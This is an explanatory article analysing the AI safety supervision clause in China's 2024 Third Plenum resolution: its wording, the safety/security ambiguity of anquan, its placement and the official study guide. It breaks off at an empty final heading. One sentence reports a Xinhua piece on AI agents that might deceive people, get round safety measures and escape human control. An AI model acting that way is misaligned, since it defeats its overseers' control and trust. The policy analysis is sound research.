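# China's 2024 Third Plenum decision to build an AI safety supervision system

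## What is a Third Plenum resolution, and what had China said about AI safety before it?

On 18 July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted a resolution on reform that covers almost every field of Chinese policy, from farmland and pensions to the armed forces. In the part on national security, the Committee promised to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Foreign analysts disagree about what this clause means. Some took it as the clearest sign until then that China's top leaders worry about frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. Others think it reflects China's older concern with content, data and state control of technology.

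Chinese statements about AI safety are hard to interpret partly because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who writes about the *anquan* of AI may mean a system that escapes its operators, a system that hackers can break into, or a chatbot that departs from the official position on Taiwan. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, uses "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

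### The Central Committee and its plenums

The Party holds a national congress every five years, and the congress forms a new Central Committee. The present one has 205 full and 171 alternate members, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's third plenums have reshaped its economy*. The Committee's full sessions are called plenums, and there are conventionally seven in each five-year term, according to China Briefing's *Introduction to China's Plenary Sessions and the CPC Central Committee*. The Politburo (Political Bureau), a much smaller group from within the Committee, meets more often and takes the shorter-term decisions. The Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee, led by the Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, is the top body.

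Formally, the Central Committee ranks above the Politburo and its Standing Committee, whose members it elected at the first plenum of the current term in October 2022 (Communist Party of China [CPC] Central Committee, 2022). In practice, the Politburo chooses the subject of a plenum and prepares the documents, which the Central Committee then discusses and approves.

Third plenums have a special reputation because of the one in 1978, which began the policy of "reform and opening up". Party leaders have since tended to use them for long-range economic reform. The 2024 Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July, followed this pattern and was not called to discuss AI. The Politburo presided, 199 full and 165 alternate members attended, and the main business was the reform resolution, according to Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee adopts resolution on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024).

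### Communiqué, resolution and explanation

The session produced three texts, which writers on the AI safety clause sometimes confuse. The first was the communiqué, a summary that the Party released on the closing day. The second was the resolution itself, the full list of reforms, which state media published on 21 July, after a press conference on 19 July. The Party usually releases a short communiqué first and the long text some days later, according to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* (2024), the record of a University of Sydney roundtable. The third was Xi's explanation, a speech in which he presented the draft to the Committee on the Politburo's behalf.

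A teachers' study pack from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) contains all three in Chinese, which makes comparison easy. The communiqué has nothing on AI. That means little, since its drafters kept to the level of headings and did not mention food safety or cybersecurity either. The AI safety clause appears in the resolution and again in Xi's explanation, which is a bit more interesting: Xi passed over most of the public-security measures in the draft and kept this one. (Two Party publishing houses also compiled a study guide for Party members, a book of 100 questions and answers on the resolution; excerpts in English are in Interpret: China's *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问*.)

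The resolution is also called a "decision", which is the more literal translation. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, in *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, reproduces the rules that have divided Chinese official documents into fifteen types since 2012. A *jueyi* (决议, "resolution") is for major decisions debated and passed at a meeting. A *jueding* (决定, "decision") is for deciding important matters and arranging the work that follows. The 2024 document is a *jueding*, although the Party's translators call it a resolution.

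### What one clause can do

The Party leadership uses resolutions to tell state bodies what it expects of them, but a resolution is not a law. The National People's Congress (NPC), the state legislature, passes China's laws, and ministries and agencies write most of the detailed regulation.

The CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) also sets out how its reforms should be carried out. Under article 57, Party committees at every level must carry out the Central Committee's decisions in their own region or department. Under article 4, major reforms need a legal basis, and lawmakers should promptly turn the results into law. Under article 60, officials still have to work out tasks, timelines and priorities, and designate a department for each reform. The AI safety clause therefore came with no agency, budget or deadline of its own.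 It falls under the general deadline for all the reforms, which is 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic.

The NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) quotes China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), calling the resolution a "programmatic document". The article sorts the legislature's resulting tasks into reforms of the people's congresses themselves, laws that the Central Committee explicitly ordered, and other reforms that cannot go ahead without the NPC. The Central Committee explicitly ordered a private sector promotion law, for example, but for AI it ordered a "system" (制度), which could mean a statute, a set of ministry rules, technical standards, a new office, or some mixture of these.

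The number of measures also limits how much any one of them can matter. A senior Party official put the total at more than 300 at the press conference, according to Caixin's *Five-Year Reform Plan Laid Out by Communist Party's Third Plenum* (2024), and they fill 60 articles. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise went through the passages on technology and found AI mentioned in only four places. Bit Wise calls the whole document aspirational, with high-level priorities but no specific targets or policies. In *The 2024 Third Plenum*, the consultancy APCO (2024) told its business clients that the effect would depend on what ministries and local governments did next. *China's Third Plenum*, a paper from Victoria University of Wellington, warns that outsiders presume such decisions guide the officials who draft five-year plans, but know little about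 how officials carry them out, or whether they carry out all of them.

The resolution was, however, drafted with care. Xi (2024) describes the process in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*. He led the drafting group, with three other members of the Standing Committee as deputies, and it began work in December 2023. In May 2024 the leadership circulated a draft among selected Party members, including retired senior officials, and consulted companies and scholars. The group received 1,911 suggestions and made 221 changes. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts at three meetings and the Politburo at two. It seems very unlikely that a promise to supervise a whole technology got through this process by accident, but the published figures don't show how long any top leader spent on it.

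A reported instruction from Xi is also weak evidence that the AI safety clause refers to something new rather than to existing AI rules. According to NPC Observer, he told the drafters to leave out reforms that the central authorities had already set in motion. But the drafters clearly did not follow this strictly. Bit Wise notes that the passages on data are largely familiar from a 2023 plan, and other articles repeat even older slogans.

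### The first strand: rules about content

By July 2024 China already had more binding rules for AI than most countries, written mainly by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces these rules back to around 2020, when Party leaders had begun to worry about recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, news and products each user of an app sees. Hundreds of millions of people were getting their news this way by then, and an algorithm that shows each of them something different can push the officially approved top stories out of sight. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio and video) raised a similar fear about what people would believe.

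The CAC answered with two regulations. From March 2022, the first required platforms that use recommendation algorithms to be more open about how the algorithms work, give users some control over personalisation, and spread "positive energy", a Party term for uplifting and politically sound material. From January 2023, the second required providers of "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes, to label AI-generated content and register users under their real names. Singer and Sheehan point out that some of these requirements, such as spreading "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The regulations' lasting effect was to give the CAC a registry in which companies must file their algorithms, and staff with experience of questioning AI companies about their products.

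It also required providers to complete *anquan* ("safety/security") evaluations of their algorithms. According to Sheehan, these were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. The evaluators were not looking for systems that could help someone make a pathogen or that resisted being switched off.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the CAC first responded with a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023. No developer could have complied with the draft, which required companies to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and all their systems' outputs. Chinese scholars objected in public and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the Interim Measures issued in July 2023 were much milder. Six other agencies signed them along with the CAC. The National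 Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, signed second, and in China the order of signatures is a fair guide to influence. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works with the CAC, then drafted detailed requirements so that developers would know how to comply.

Regulators continued to emphasize content after the softening. CAC teams audited chatbots, focusing heavily on whether they gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, and 64 generative AI services filed with the regulator in 2023. Singer and Sheehan conclude that until late 2022 "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control, or rules to keep politically sensitive or illegal material out of what AI systems produce and spread. They also write that in 2023 and 2024 the government was anxious to catch up with American companies and put off its plans for a comprehensive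 AI law. Those plans were still on hold when the Third Plenum adopted the AI safety clause.

### "Safe/secure, reliable and controllable"

Party leaders had for years called for officials to ensure that AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", a phrase older than any of China's chatbot rules. Judging by the context in which leaders used it, Sheehan thinks that, at least before 2021, they were concerned with national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less with whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. English readers who know some AI safety research may assume the phrase, especially "controllable", refers to the behavior of the systems.

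His argument depends on who is supposed to have control. AI safety researchers worry that nobody can control the system, but in Chinese technology policy "controllable" usually comes up in connection with foreign suppliers. In the resolution's article on supply chains, for example, the Central Committee wants chips, basic software and other key goods to come from supply chains that are "self-supporting and risk-controllable" (自主可控). Xi also complained in his explanation about over-reliance on core technologies "controlled by others". In this sense, an AI system is controllable if China does not depend on a foreign company or government for it.

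This is an inference from context. A leader who feared runaway AI could have used the same words, so analysts gave more weight to a different phrase that specifies who is in control.

### The second strand: human control

The formula first appeared in September 2021, in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, written by an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. One of its six norms includes a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This means human control of machines rather than national control of technology. But the norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry's advisers, and Sheehan does not treat them as proof of what the Party leadership thought.

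Chinese scientists were already going further. Also in 2021, Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. The paper argued that such a system might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made the same case for years, but this paper was notable because of Gao, who as late as August 2024 was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

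After ChatGPT's release, the best-known Chinese voice on AI safety was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and a winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. It warned of large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, and urged big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms. The overlap matters because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and have more say in policy than technology executives do, roughly the reverse of the United States.

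In the same month Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules on AI. It repeated, almost word for word, the 2021 formula that AI should always remain "under human control". The Party's top leader had now endorsed an idea that came from one ministry's expert committee. A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside the United States and the European Union.

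Both steps were acts of foreign policy, and neither is as strong as it looks. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from global rule-making, which was reason enough to sign regardless of their views on the risks. The American and Chinese governments also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these stalled. The Americans brought some of their best technical people to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation was made up more of diplomats.

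Meanwhile, in March 2024, Yao and other senior Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement recommending red lines for AI developers. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese model company, also signed, and in May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, shortly before the plenum, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued that researchers urgently needed to shift effort towards safety. Gao Wen, whose 2021 paper had been among the first Chinese warnings, told the same conference that AGI was a distant possibility.

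## What does the AI safety clause say, and where does it stand in the resolution?

The clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, is twelve characters long and gives no example of a risk. It is the second half of a sentence whose first half is about cybersecurity. In the official English version, by the Party's Central Institute of Party History and Literature, the CPC Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

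The official translators introduced part of the difference. Chinese nouns have no plural form, so "systems" could just as well be "a system". "To ensure" has no counterpart in the Chinese, where the clause is a verb followed by a string of nouns: establish, artificial intelligence, *anquan*, *jianguan* (supervision), *zhidu* (system). The official English gives the system a purpose, keeping AI safe, which a Chinese reader has to infer from the nouns. Sheehan's wording is clumsier but a better basis for argument.

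### "Establish", "supervision" and "system"

The AI safety clause is in article 51 of the resolution, and it is the only item there that uses the verb 建立 (*jianli*, "establish"). In the Chinese text in the Beijing Institute of Technology pack, every other item in the article uses a verb for working on something that already exists, such as 健全 and 完善 (both roughly "improve"), 强化 and 加强 ("strengthen"), or 提高 ("raise"). The line on generative AI in article 40 also uses "improve". So the drafters treated the management of generative AI as already in place, but the supervision of AI safety as something China still lacked.

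The verb "establish" counts against reading the clause as a continuation of existing policy. The CAC's rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots were in force by July 2024 and already required *anquan* evaluations, so "improve" would have been the obvious verb if the Committee had only those rules in mind. In his explanation of the draft, Xi also distinguished between improving existing institutions and "filling institutional gaps in new areas", and "establish" seems to fit the second.

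But the drafters also used "establish" for things that already existed in some form. The Committee promises to establish an efficient system for managing intellectual property, although China has had patent and trademark offices for decades. It also promises to "move faster to establish" a housing system that supports both renting and buying, which implies that the work had begun. "Establish" can therefore mean gathering scattered pieces into one system. Its use in the AI clause suggests that the drafters did not think the existing AI rules amounted to a system of AI safety supervision, but it does not show whether the new system would cover different risks.

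The noun 监管 (*jianguan*) combines a character for watching with one for managing, and it is the usual word for what a financial or market regulator does. "Oversight" is a little weak for it. The official translators also use "oversight" for people's congresses checking on government bodies, where the Chinese has a different word, 监督 (*jiandu*). Elsewhere they translate *jianguan* as "regulation" (of the platform economy, meaning large internet companies), "supervision" (of social security funds) and "monitoring" (of biological risks). The best parallel is in article 48, where the Committee calls for a 监管制度, the same compound as in the AI safety clause, for factories and other fixed sources of pollution. That system is based on emissions permits, so the term can cover rules that require a company to get permission before it acts. The AI clause doesn't specify permits or any other instrument.

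The last noun, *zhidu* (制度), does not specify what form the system will take, but elsewhere in the resolution it mostly refers to rules and procedures, such as childbirth subsidies, a reserve fund for company research, the sealing of records of minor offences, and regular reports on how the constitution is implemented. When the Committee wanted a new body, it named one. Article 39 calls for coordination agencies (机构) for cultural heritage and, in the same sentence, an inspection *zhidu*. The AI clause mentions only a *zhidu*, so a new AI safety agency would be compatible with it, but the Committee did not promise one.

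The nouns in the Chinese phrase can also be grouped in two ways, and no English version can keep both. The phrase can mean a supervision system for "AI safety" or a system for the "safety supervision" of AI. The first reading makes AI safety a subject of its own, and English readers will think of the research field with that name, which is largely about extreme risks. In the second, safety supervision is something the state does to many things and will now do to AI as well. Article 44 uses "safety supervision" (安全监管) in this way for social security funds, which should be "kept safe through supervision" in the official translation. The difference between the two readings is slight in Chinese but much larger in English, because "AI safety" has become a term of art.

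### "Safety" or "security"?

Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thinks the double meaning of *anquan* causes real problems in engineering. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that Chinese technical writers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. As a rule of thumb, Zhao borrows a distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, who define safety in terms of the harm a system does to its environment and security in terms of the harm the environment does to the system. A car that fails to see a pedestrian is a safety problem, while a hacker taking over the car's software is a security problem that may then become a safety problem.

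The clause's meaning depends heavily on which English word is used in translation. With "safety", it reads "establish an AI safety supervision system", and the aim is to prevent AI systems from hurting the people around them. A regulator might then treat AI roughly as other regulators treat medicines, with tests before release and accident reports afterwards. The harms could range from a driverless car hitting someone to a model escaping its operators' control.

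With "security", the clause becomes "establish an AI security supervision system". BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) uses nearly the same wording: "Will set up AI security supervision system". Readers of this version would picture a regulator more like a cybersecurity inspector, guarding against attacks on AI such as model theft or tampering with training data, and would hardly think of runaway AI.

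The meaning of *anquan* here has to be read from its context. The word occurs seven times in article 51, counting the heading.

| Chinese | Word for word | Official English | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 公共安全 | public *anquan* | public security | any large harm to the public |
| 大安全 | big *anquan* | overall safety | disasters and emergencies |
| 安全生产 | *anquan* production | workplace safety | accidents that hurt workers |
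| 食品药品安全 | food and drug *anquan* | food and drug safety | products that hurt consumers |
| 生物安全 | biological *anquan* | biosafety and biosecurity | organisms, released by accident or on purpose |
| 网络安全 | network *anquan* | cybersecurity | attacks on networks |
| 人工智能安全 | AI *anquan* | the safety of artificial intelligence | not stated |

The translators used "safety" four times, "security" twice, and both words for biology, where English has two established terms and Chinese has one. For AI they used "safety" alone. Because they were the Party's own translators, this is some evidence that people close to the drafting understood the clause to be about harm from AI systems, as with food and drugs, rather than attacks on them. The evidence is limited because Chinese officials carry out the Chinese text, not the English.

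The word "safety" in the translation also does not establish that the clause is about frontier AI risk rather than content control, and "security" would not have ruled that reading out, because the two English words don't match the two readings. A chatbot that spreads false rumours harms its surroundings, so by Zhao's rule of thumb content control falls under safety. A terrorist using a model to design a pathogen is a frontier risk, but Zhao's glossary puts misuse under AI security. The British government has used both words for the same body, which it founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate frontier models and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and criminal misuse. The usual Chinese word is the same in both names.

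Chinese specialists had also been using "AI *anquan*" as a broad term for years. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives English excerpts from a white paper on AI *anquan* by CAICT, a government think tank for information technology. CAICT put four kinds of risk under AI and cyberspace: network attacks, data problems, flawed algorithms, and "information security", which included the content that AI helps to spread. Beyond these, it listed unemployment and threats to military and political security. It also covered the use of AI to censor harmful material and monitor public opinion, which it called "security applications". It recommended an AI security management system and pilots of "safety supervision" for recommendation algorithms, self-driving vehicles, service robots and smart homes.

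An official who had learned the term from papers like this one would not have thought that AI *anquan* excluded content or meant mainly loss of control. But the white paper came out before ChatGPT and more than five years before the resolution, and the term may well have narrowed in between.

### Article 51, item by item

The English heading of article 51, "Improving the public security governance mechanisms", is a bit misleading. In writing about China, "public security" often means the police, and the official translators use it that way in article 35, for 公安. Article 51 is about 公共安全, the safety of the public at large, and organised crime is covered in the next article.

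The first and longest sentence covers emergencies. The Committee calls for improving the system for handling major sudden events, command arrangements, local capacity, and disaster prevention and relief. For workplaces, it wants officials to find and fix hazards, and to trace responsibility back after something goes wrong. The line on food and drugs concerns who is responsible for safety. For biological risks, the Committee calls for supervision, early warning, and prevention and control.

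The earlier sentences give some detail about what officials are supposed to do, but the last gives much less. There the Committee calls for strengthening the institutional structure (体制) for cybersecurity, which Sheehan fairly calls vague, and for establishing the AI safety supervision system. It does not ask for early warning about AI, as it does for biology, or for any way of assigning responsibility.

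In the Chinese text, emergencies, workplaces, food and drugs, and biology each have their own sentence, and only cybersecurity and AI share one. The English translation also puts food and drugs in the same sentence as biology, so the pairing of cybersecurity and AI looks ordinary there.

### The other three mentions of AI

Article 8, in the part on economic development, lists AI as one of eight strategic industries, along with aerospace, biomedicine and quantum technology. The Committee wants to improve the policies and "governance systems" for promoting these industries and to steer new ones towards "sound and orderly development". Article 28 includes AI among several fields in which China will build platforms for cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment and infrastructure abroad.

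The third mention, in article 40, matters most for interpreting the clause. There the Committee promises to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The article is about cyberspace but belongs to the part on culture, and Xi also listed cyberspace governance among the cultural reforms when he presented the draft. The line on generative AI comes right after a call for joint management of news propaganda and online public opinion, and before provisions on the online environment and the protection of minors.

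In *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a client note dated the day after the resolution came out, the consultancy Hutong Research wrote that Beijing still sees AI governance "from a content-centric lens". Its analysts pointed to the text surrounding the line on generative AI and to the CAC's habit of extending its internet rules to each new technology. This is a sound reading of article 40, but they presented it as the resolution's approach to AI governance in general. They did not discuss article 51, where the surrounding text supports a different conclusion.

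### The argument from placement

Sheehan makes the argument from article 51 most fully. It has five steps, and he leaves the third and the fifth unstated:

1. The clause belongs to the part of the resolution on national security, in the article on public security governance.
2. The other items in that article are mostly large-scale dangers to the public, such as disasters, unsafe food and drugs, and biological threats.
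3. Drafters group like with like, so the AI risks in question are dangers of the same kind.
4. Generative AI has its own line elsewhere, in the article on cyberspace.
5. Drafters do not deal with the same matter in two places.

Sheehan concludes from the first three steps that the clause appears to refer to large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or public health threats. He concludes "with confidence" from the last two that it does not refer to the Party's concerns about the content that generative AI creates. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, interprets the placement similarly. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk that covers the resolution and the Party's study materials, Ng (2024) describes AI safety as classed with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

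The layout of the resolution gives the argument considerable support. The drafters put online opinion and content in the part on culture and network security in the part on national security, and a line on AI follows each. The layout also counts against other narrow interpretations, which Sheehan doesn't consider. Data security has its own line in article 9, on the digital economy. Article 12 covers supply chain security, and article 14 has a warning system for risks to "science and technology security". If the Committee had been thinking only of data leaks or dependence on foreign chips, those articles would have been better places for the clause.

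The fifth step is the weakest, because the drafters sometimes dealt with one matter in two places. The protection of Chinese investment abroad appears in article 26, under opening up, as a service to investors, and in article 53, under national security, as a risk to the country. Generative AI could have been split in the same way, with everyday management in article 40 and serious dangers in article 51. If someone used AI to spread false reports during an earthquake, that would be both an online content problem and a public emergency. So "with confidence" is too strong if it means that the clause excludes content altogether. It is much more plausible that content is not the clause's main subject. *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, does not separate the two provisions and presents the safety system as "in line with" the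 goal of managing generative AI.

Sheehan's comparison is with disasters and public health, but the clause shares its sentence with cybersecurity, which is a bigger problem for his reading. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which wrote the chatbot rules, also regulates cybersecurity, and CAICT's researchers had even classed harmful content under cyberspace security. Read alongside cybersecurity, the clause could well be about the CAC's usual concerns. Sheehan mentions the cybersecurity line but says only that it is vague.

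Two points together make it more likely than not that the drafters saw AI as a hazard in its own right, one that they associated with networks, though neither point is decisive. If they had thought of AI safety as a branch of cybersecurity, they would hardly have needed a separate clause for it, with its own verb and its own system. The article also moves from floods and factory accidents through food and biology to networks and AI. That order may simply run from the oldest hazards to the newest, which would put networks and AI together without making them the same.

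Even if Sheehan is right about the kind of risk, the list doesn't show how severe the leaders thought it could be. Article 51 covers epidemics and earthquakes, but also falls from scaffolding and bad batches of medicine. Rules for driverless cars, medical software and service robots would fit there even if the drafters had given no thought to systems that humans cannot control. The larger heading doesn't settle the question either, because the Party's idea of national security is so broad that the same part of the resolution includes citizen hotlines and psychological counselling. To convey scale, the drafters called the emergencies in the first sentence of article 51 "major" (重大), but they used neither that word nor any other adjective for the risks from AI.

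## What did the official explanatory materials say?

Party officials and state media published many materials about the resolution in the weeks after the plenum. Four are relevant to the AI safety clause: Xi's speech presenting the draft; the study guide for Party members; the Xinhua news agency's 12 August 2024 interview with Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC; and an article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper.

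Xi's speech carries the most authority of the four. The study guide comes second, since presses under two of the Party's central departments compiled it to teach officials how to understand the resolution. Zhuang spoke for one agency, though it is the main one for AI. The authority of the *People's Daily* article is hard to judge, because the paper publishes both the leadership's own editorials and opinion pieces by professors. The more authoritative sources tend to give less detail. Xi was the briefest, and the newspaper article has the most specific language about advanced AI.

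### Xi's speech to the plenum

Xi included the AI safety clause in his summary of the national security reforms, but he gave no reason for it and no example of a risk. The resolution also mentions AI in its passages on future industries, the Belt and Road Initiative and cyberspace governance. Xi spoke about all three subjects without mentioning AI, so safety supervision was the only AI matter he raised with the Committee.

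The speech summarises the whole resolution in a few pages, and a speaker with so little room will favour new measures like this one. Including the clause therefore shows only that Xi, or whoever drafted the speech for him, thought it worth the Committee's attention, not which dangers they had in mind.

Elsewhere in the speech, Xi gave the need to deal with major risks as one of his four reasons for holding a plenum on reform. He warned that "black swan" events (rare, unexpected shocks) and "gray rhino" events (large, obvious dangers that people ignore) could happen at any time. His examples were regional conflicts, worsening global problems and foreign attempts to contain China. The only technological weakness he raised was foreign control of core technologies. He did not mention runaway AI as a possible unpredictable event.

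### Who wrote the study guide?

The Party launched five books on the plenum on 24 July, six days after the meeting closed, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024). Two were booklets on the resolution and the communiqué, and the others included study guides. Six days is too short to write, clear and print a book of 100 answers, so the compilers almost certainly worked from a draft of the resolution. Their answer on AI therefore records what people close to the drafting thought in July, before foreign commentary on the clause could influence them.

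The fullest English source is CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, a set of excerpts from a Party study book, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It credits the book to teams at two publishers. One is Study Press (also called Xuexi Publishing House), which the Party's Propaganda Department set up in 1993 and which mainly produces study materials for officials, according to CSIS's *Study Press*. The other is the Party Building Books Publishing House, founded in 1992 and affiliated with the Organization Department, according to CSIS's *Party Building Books Publishing House*. The Propaganda Department oversees the Party's messages and the Organization Department its personnel. The book is therefore a reliable guide to what the Party wanted its members to repeat about the clause, but a less reliable guide to what regulators planned,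 because neither department regulates technology.

A second official book has a title similar to the study guide's. CSIS's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee* describes it as a collection of essays in which state councilors and ministers explain the reforms, including one on the armed forces and one on corruption. Each essay carries the authority of the official who signed it, whereas the study guide's answers have no individual author.

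Whether Xi personally helped edit the study guide is disputed. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that he "is said to have personally edited" it, but did not name a source. ("Doomer" is slang for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.) Ng went further and described the study materials as co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, also without giving a source.

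The publishing details support neither claim and list only the teams at the two presses. Xi and three other Standing Committee members led the drafting of the resolution itself. Ng attributes the study materials to the same sort of line-up, so someone may have confused the resolution with the books about it. Alternatively, the leaders' names may head an editorial board. The claim would then be nominally true, but it would be little evidence of who wrote the answer on AI or how closely Xi read it.

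The Economist presents the guide's language on AI as a clue to Xi's own thinking, which it would be if he had edited the guide himself. If he did not, the guide is an approved account for Party members, as its publishers say. Its compilers would not have contradicted Xi on a subject like this, but wording he merely accepted is much weaker evidence of his views than wording he shaped, and nobody has shown that he shaped it.

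### Question 97: why China should supervise AI safety

The official explanatory materials include a separate question on the AI safety clause, number 97 of about 100. The decision contains more than 300 reforms, so many had to share a question or were left out, and having a separate one indicates some importance. Support for talent recruited from overseas and adaptation to climate change also have their own questions. The materials treat AI safety as a serious reform, but there is no sign that it ranked near the top.

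The English wording is especially unreliable here. For the same Chinese words, CSIS's translators use "AI safety" in the heading of question 97 and "AI security" in the first sentence of the answer. They also call Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit an "AI Security Summit".

The answer's short introduction presents the clause as a way to coordinate development and *anquan*, a standard Party pairing, and calls AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that other industries follow its lead. It then places AI *anquan* within the Overall National Security Outlook, Xi's doctrine that national security extends far beyond defence. The book's answer to question 95, on national security in general, lists sixteen fields that the doctrine covers, among them nuclear matters, biology, networks, the deep sea and the polar regions, but not AI. The list is open-ended, so the two answers don't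 contradict each other, but AI seems to have been too recent an addition to the doctrine to appear in the standard list. That fits the verb "establish" in the clause.

The introduction ends with Xi's instructions to study and prevent the potential risks of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable". In this old formula, "controllable" may well refer to Chinese control over the technology.

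Three reasons follow, and the compilers call each one an "inevitable requirement".

The compilers write that after more than 60 years, AI has entered a new period of explosive growth, with breakthroughs in "general AI as represented by large models and generative AI". The Chinese term for "general AI", 通用人工智能, is also the usual term for AGI. But the compilers apply it to systems that already existed in 2024, so their use of it is not evidence that they expected machines to surpass people.

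The compilers then give the answer's only list of risks. AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe on privacy, and challenge the norms of international relations. These effects may in turn deeply affect government management, economic security, social stability and even global governance. They conclude that the state must use regulation for "forward-looking prevention" and reduce the risks as far as possible.

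This list does not include loss of human control, biological weapons or any other frontier AI risk. It also leaves out politically unacceptable chatbot answers and fabricated news, which had taken up most of the CAC's effort on AI. Read literally, the list concerns AI's effects on society as a whole, although "social stability" can cover almost anything the Party dislikes, including such content.

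Most of this language is also much older than the resolution. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed the same four problems in nearly the same words in its AI development plan of July 2017, and followed them with the same call for forward-looking prevention. So the compilers were reusing approved text, which makes the list poor evidence for either reading of the clause, because its gaps may reflect only what officials were worried about in 2017. Sheehan correctly reports that the official explainer referred to employment, privacy and international norms but to no frontier risks. But because most of the wording was reused, the passage can hardly be a considered judgement, made in 2024, about which risks deserved a new system.

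The compilers could have updated the explanation to cover loss of control, which official media were already discussing. On 17 July, while the plenum was still in session, Xinhua published an article on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the article covered the possibility that agents might deceive people, get round safety measures and escape human control, and it drew on the 2023 paper by Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Either the compilers did not think such risks belonged in an explanation for ordinary officials, or they chose the safest available wording.

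**Development has to be of high quality.** "High-quality development" is the Party's term for growth that relies on innovation and efficiency, and the explanatory materials call AI an important engine for it. They recommend developing and governing at the same time, so that China doesn't repeat its past mistake of "development first, governance later". They also say officials should recognise that a disruptive technology may carry safety risks that are hard to foresee, assess the loopholes and blind spots in each "disruptive innovation", and deal with them promptly.

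This is the part of the answer closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The first reason lists known social problems, but here the compilers write about dangers nobody has identified yet, and they want someone to look for these whenever a major innovation appears. A regulator could use this language to justify testing powerful models before release, or equally apply it to driverless taxis. The compilers mention neither, and the passage is so general that its main lesson is that supervision should not wait for an accident.

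**China should help to lead global governance.** The compilers state that AI is tied to the destiny of all mankind and that all countries take its supervision seriously. They cite American safety standards, the European Union's regulation and the British summit to show that supervising AI is normal for a major power, but they do not recommend copying any of them. Ng describes this as a positive reference to Western efforts, which seems fair as long as it isn't taken for an endorsement of their content.

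The rest of the third reason concerns diplomacy. The compilers praise Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, promise "Chinese solutions", and call for more technology sharing and a smaller gap between countries in access to AI. They also oppose "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the American slogan for tight restrictions on a few key technologies. CSIS's translators render the phrase less precisely as "walled gardens".

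The compilers' summary of Xi's initiative mentions its people-centred approach, the use of AI for good, equality, mutual benefit and respect for human rights. It omits the sentence that AI should always remain under human control. Analysts who think that the leadership worries about frontier AI rely heavily on that sentence, and an official explanation of AI safety that discusses the initiative was an obvious place to repeat it. One omission proves little, particularly in a paragraph about China's standing abroad, but the compilers would probably have included the sentence if human control had been the purpose of the new system.

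### What the guide leaves open

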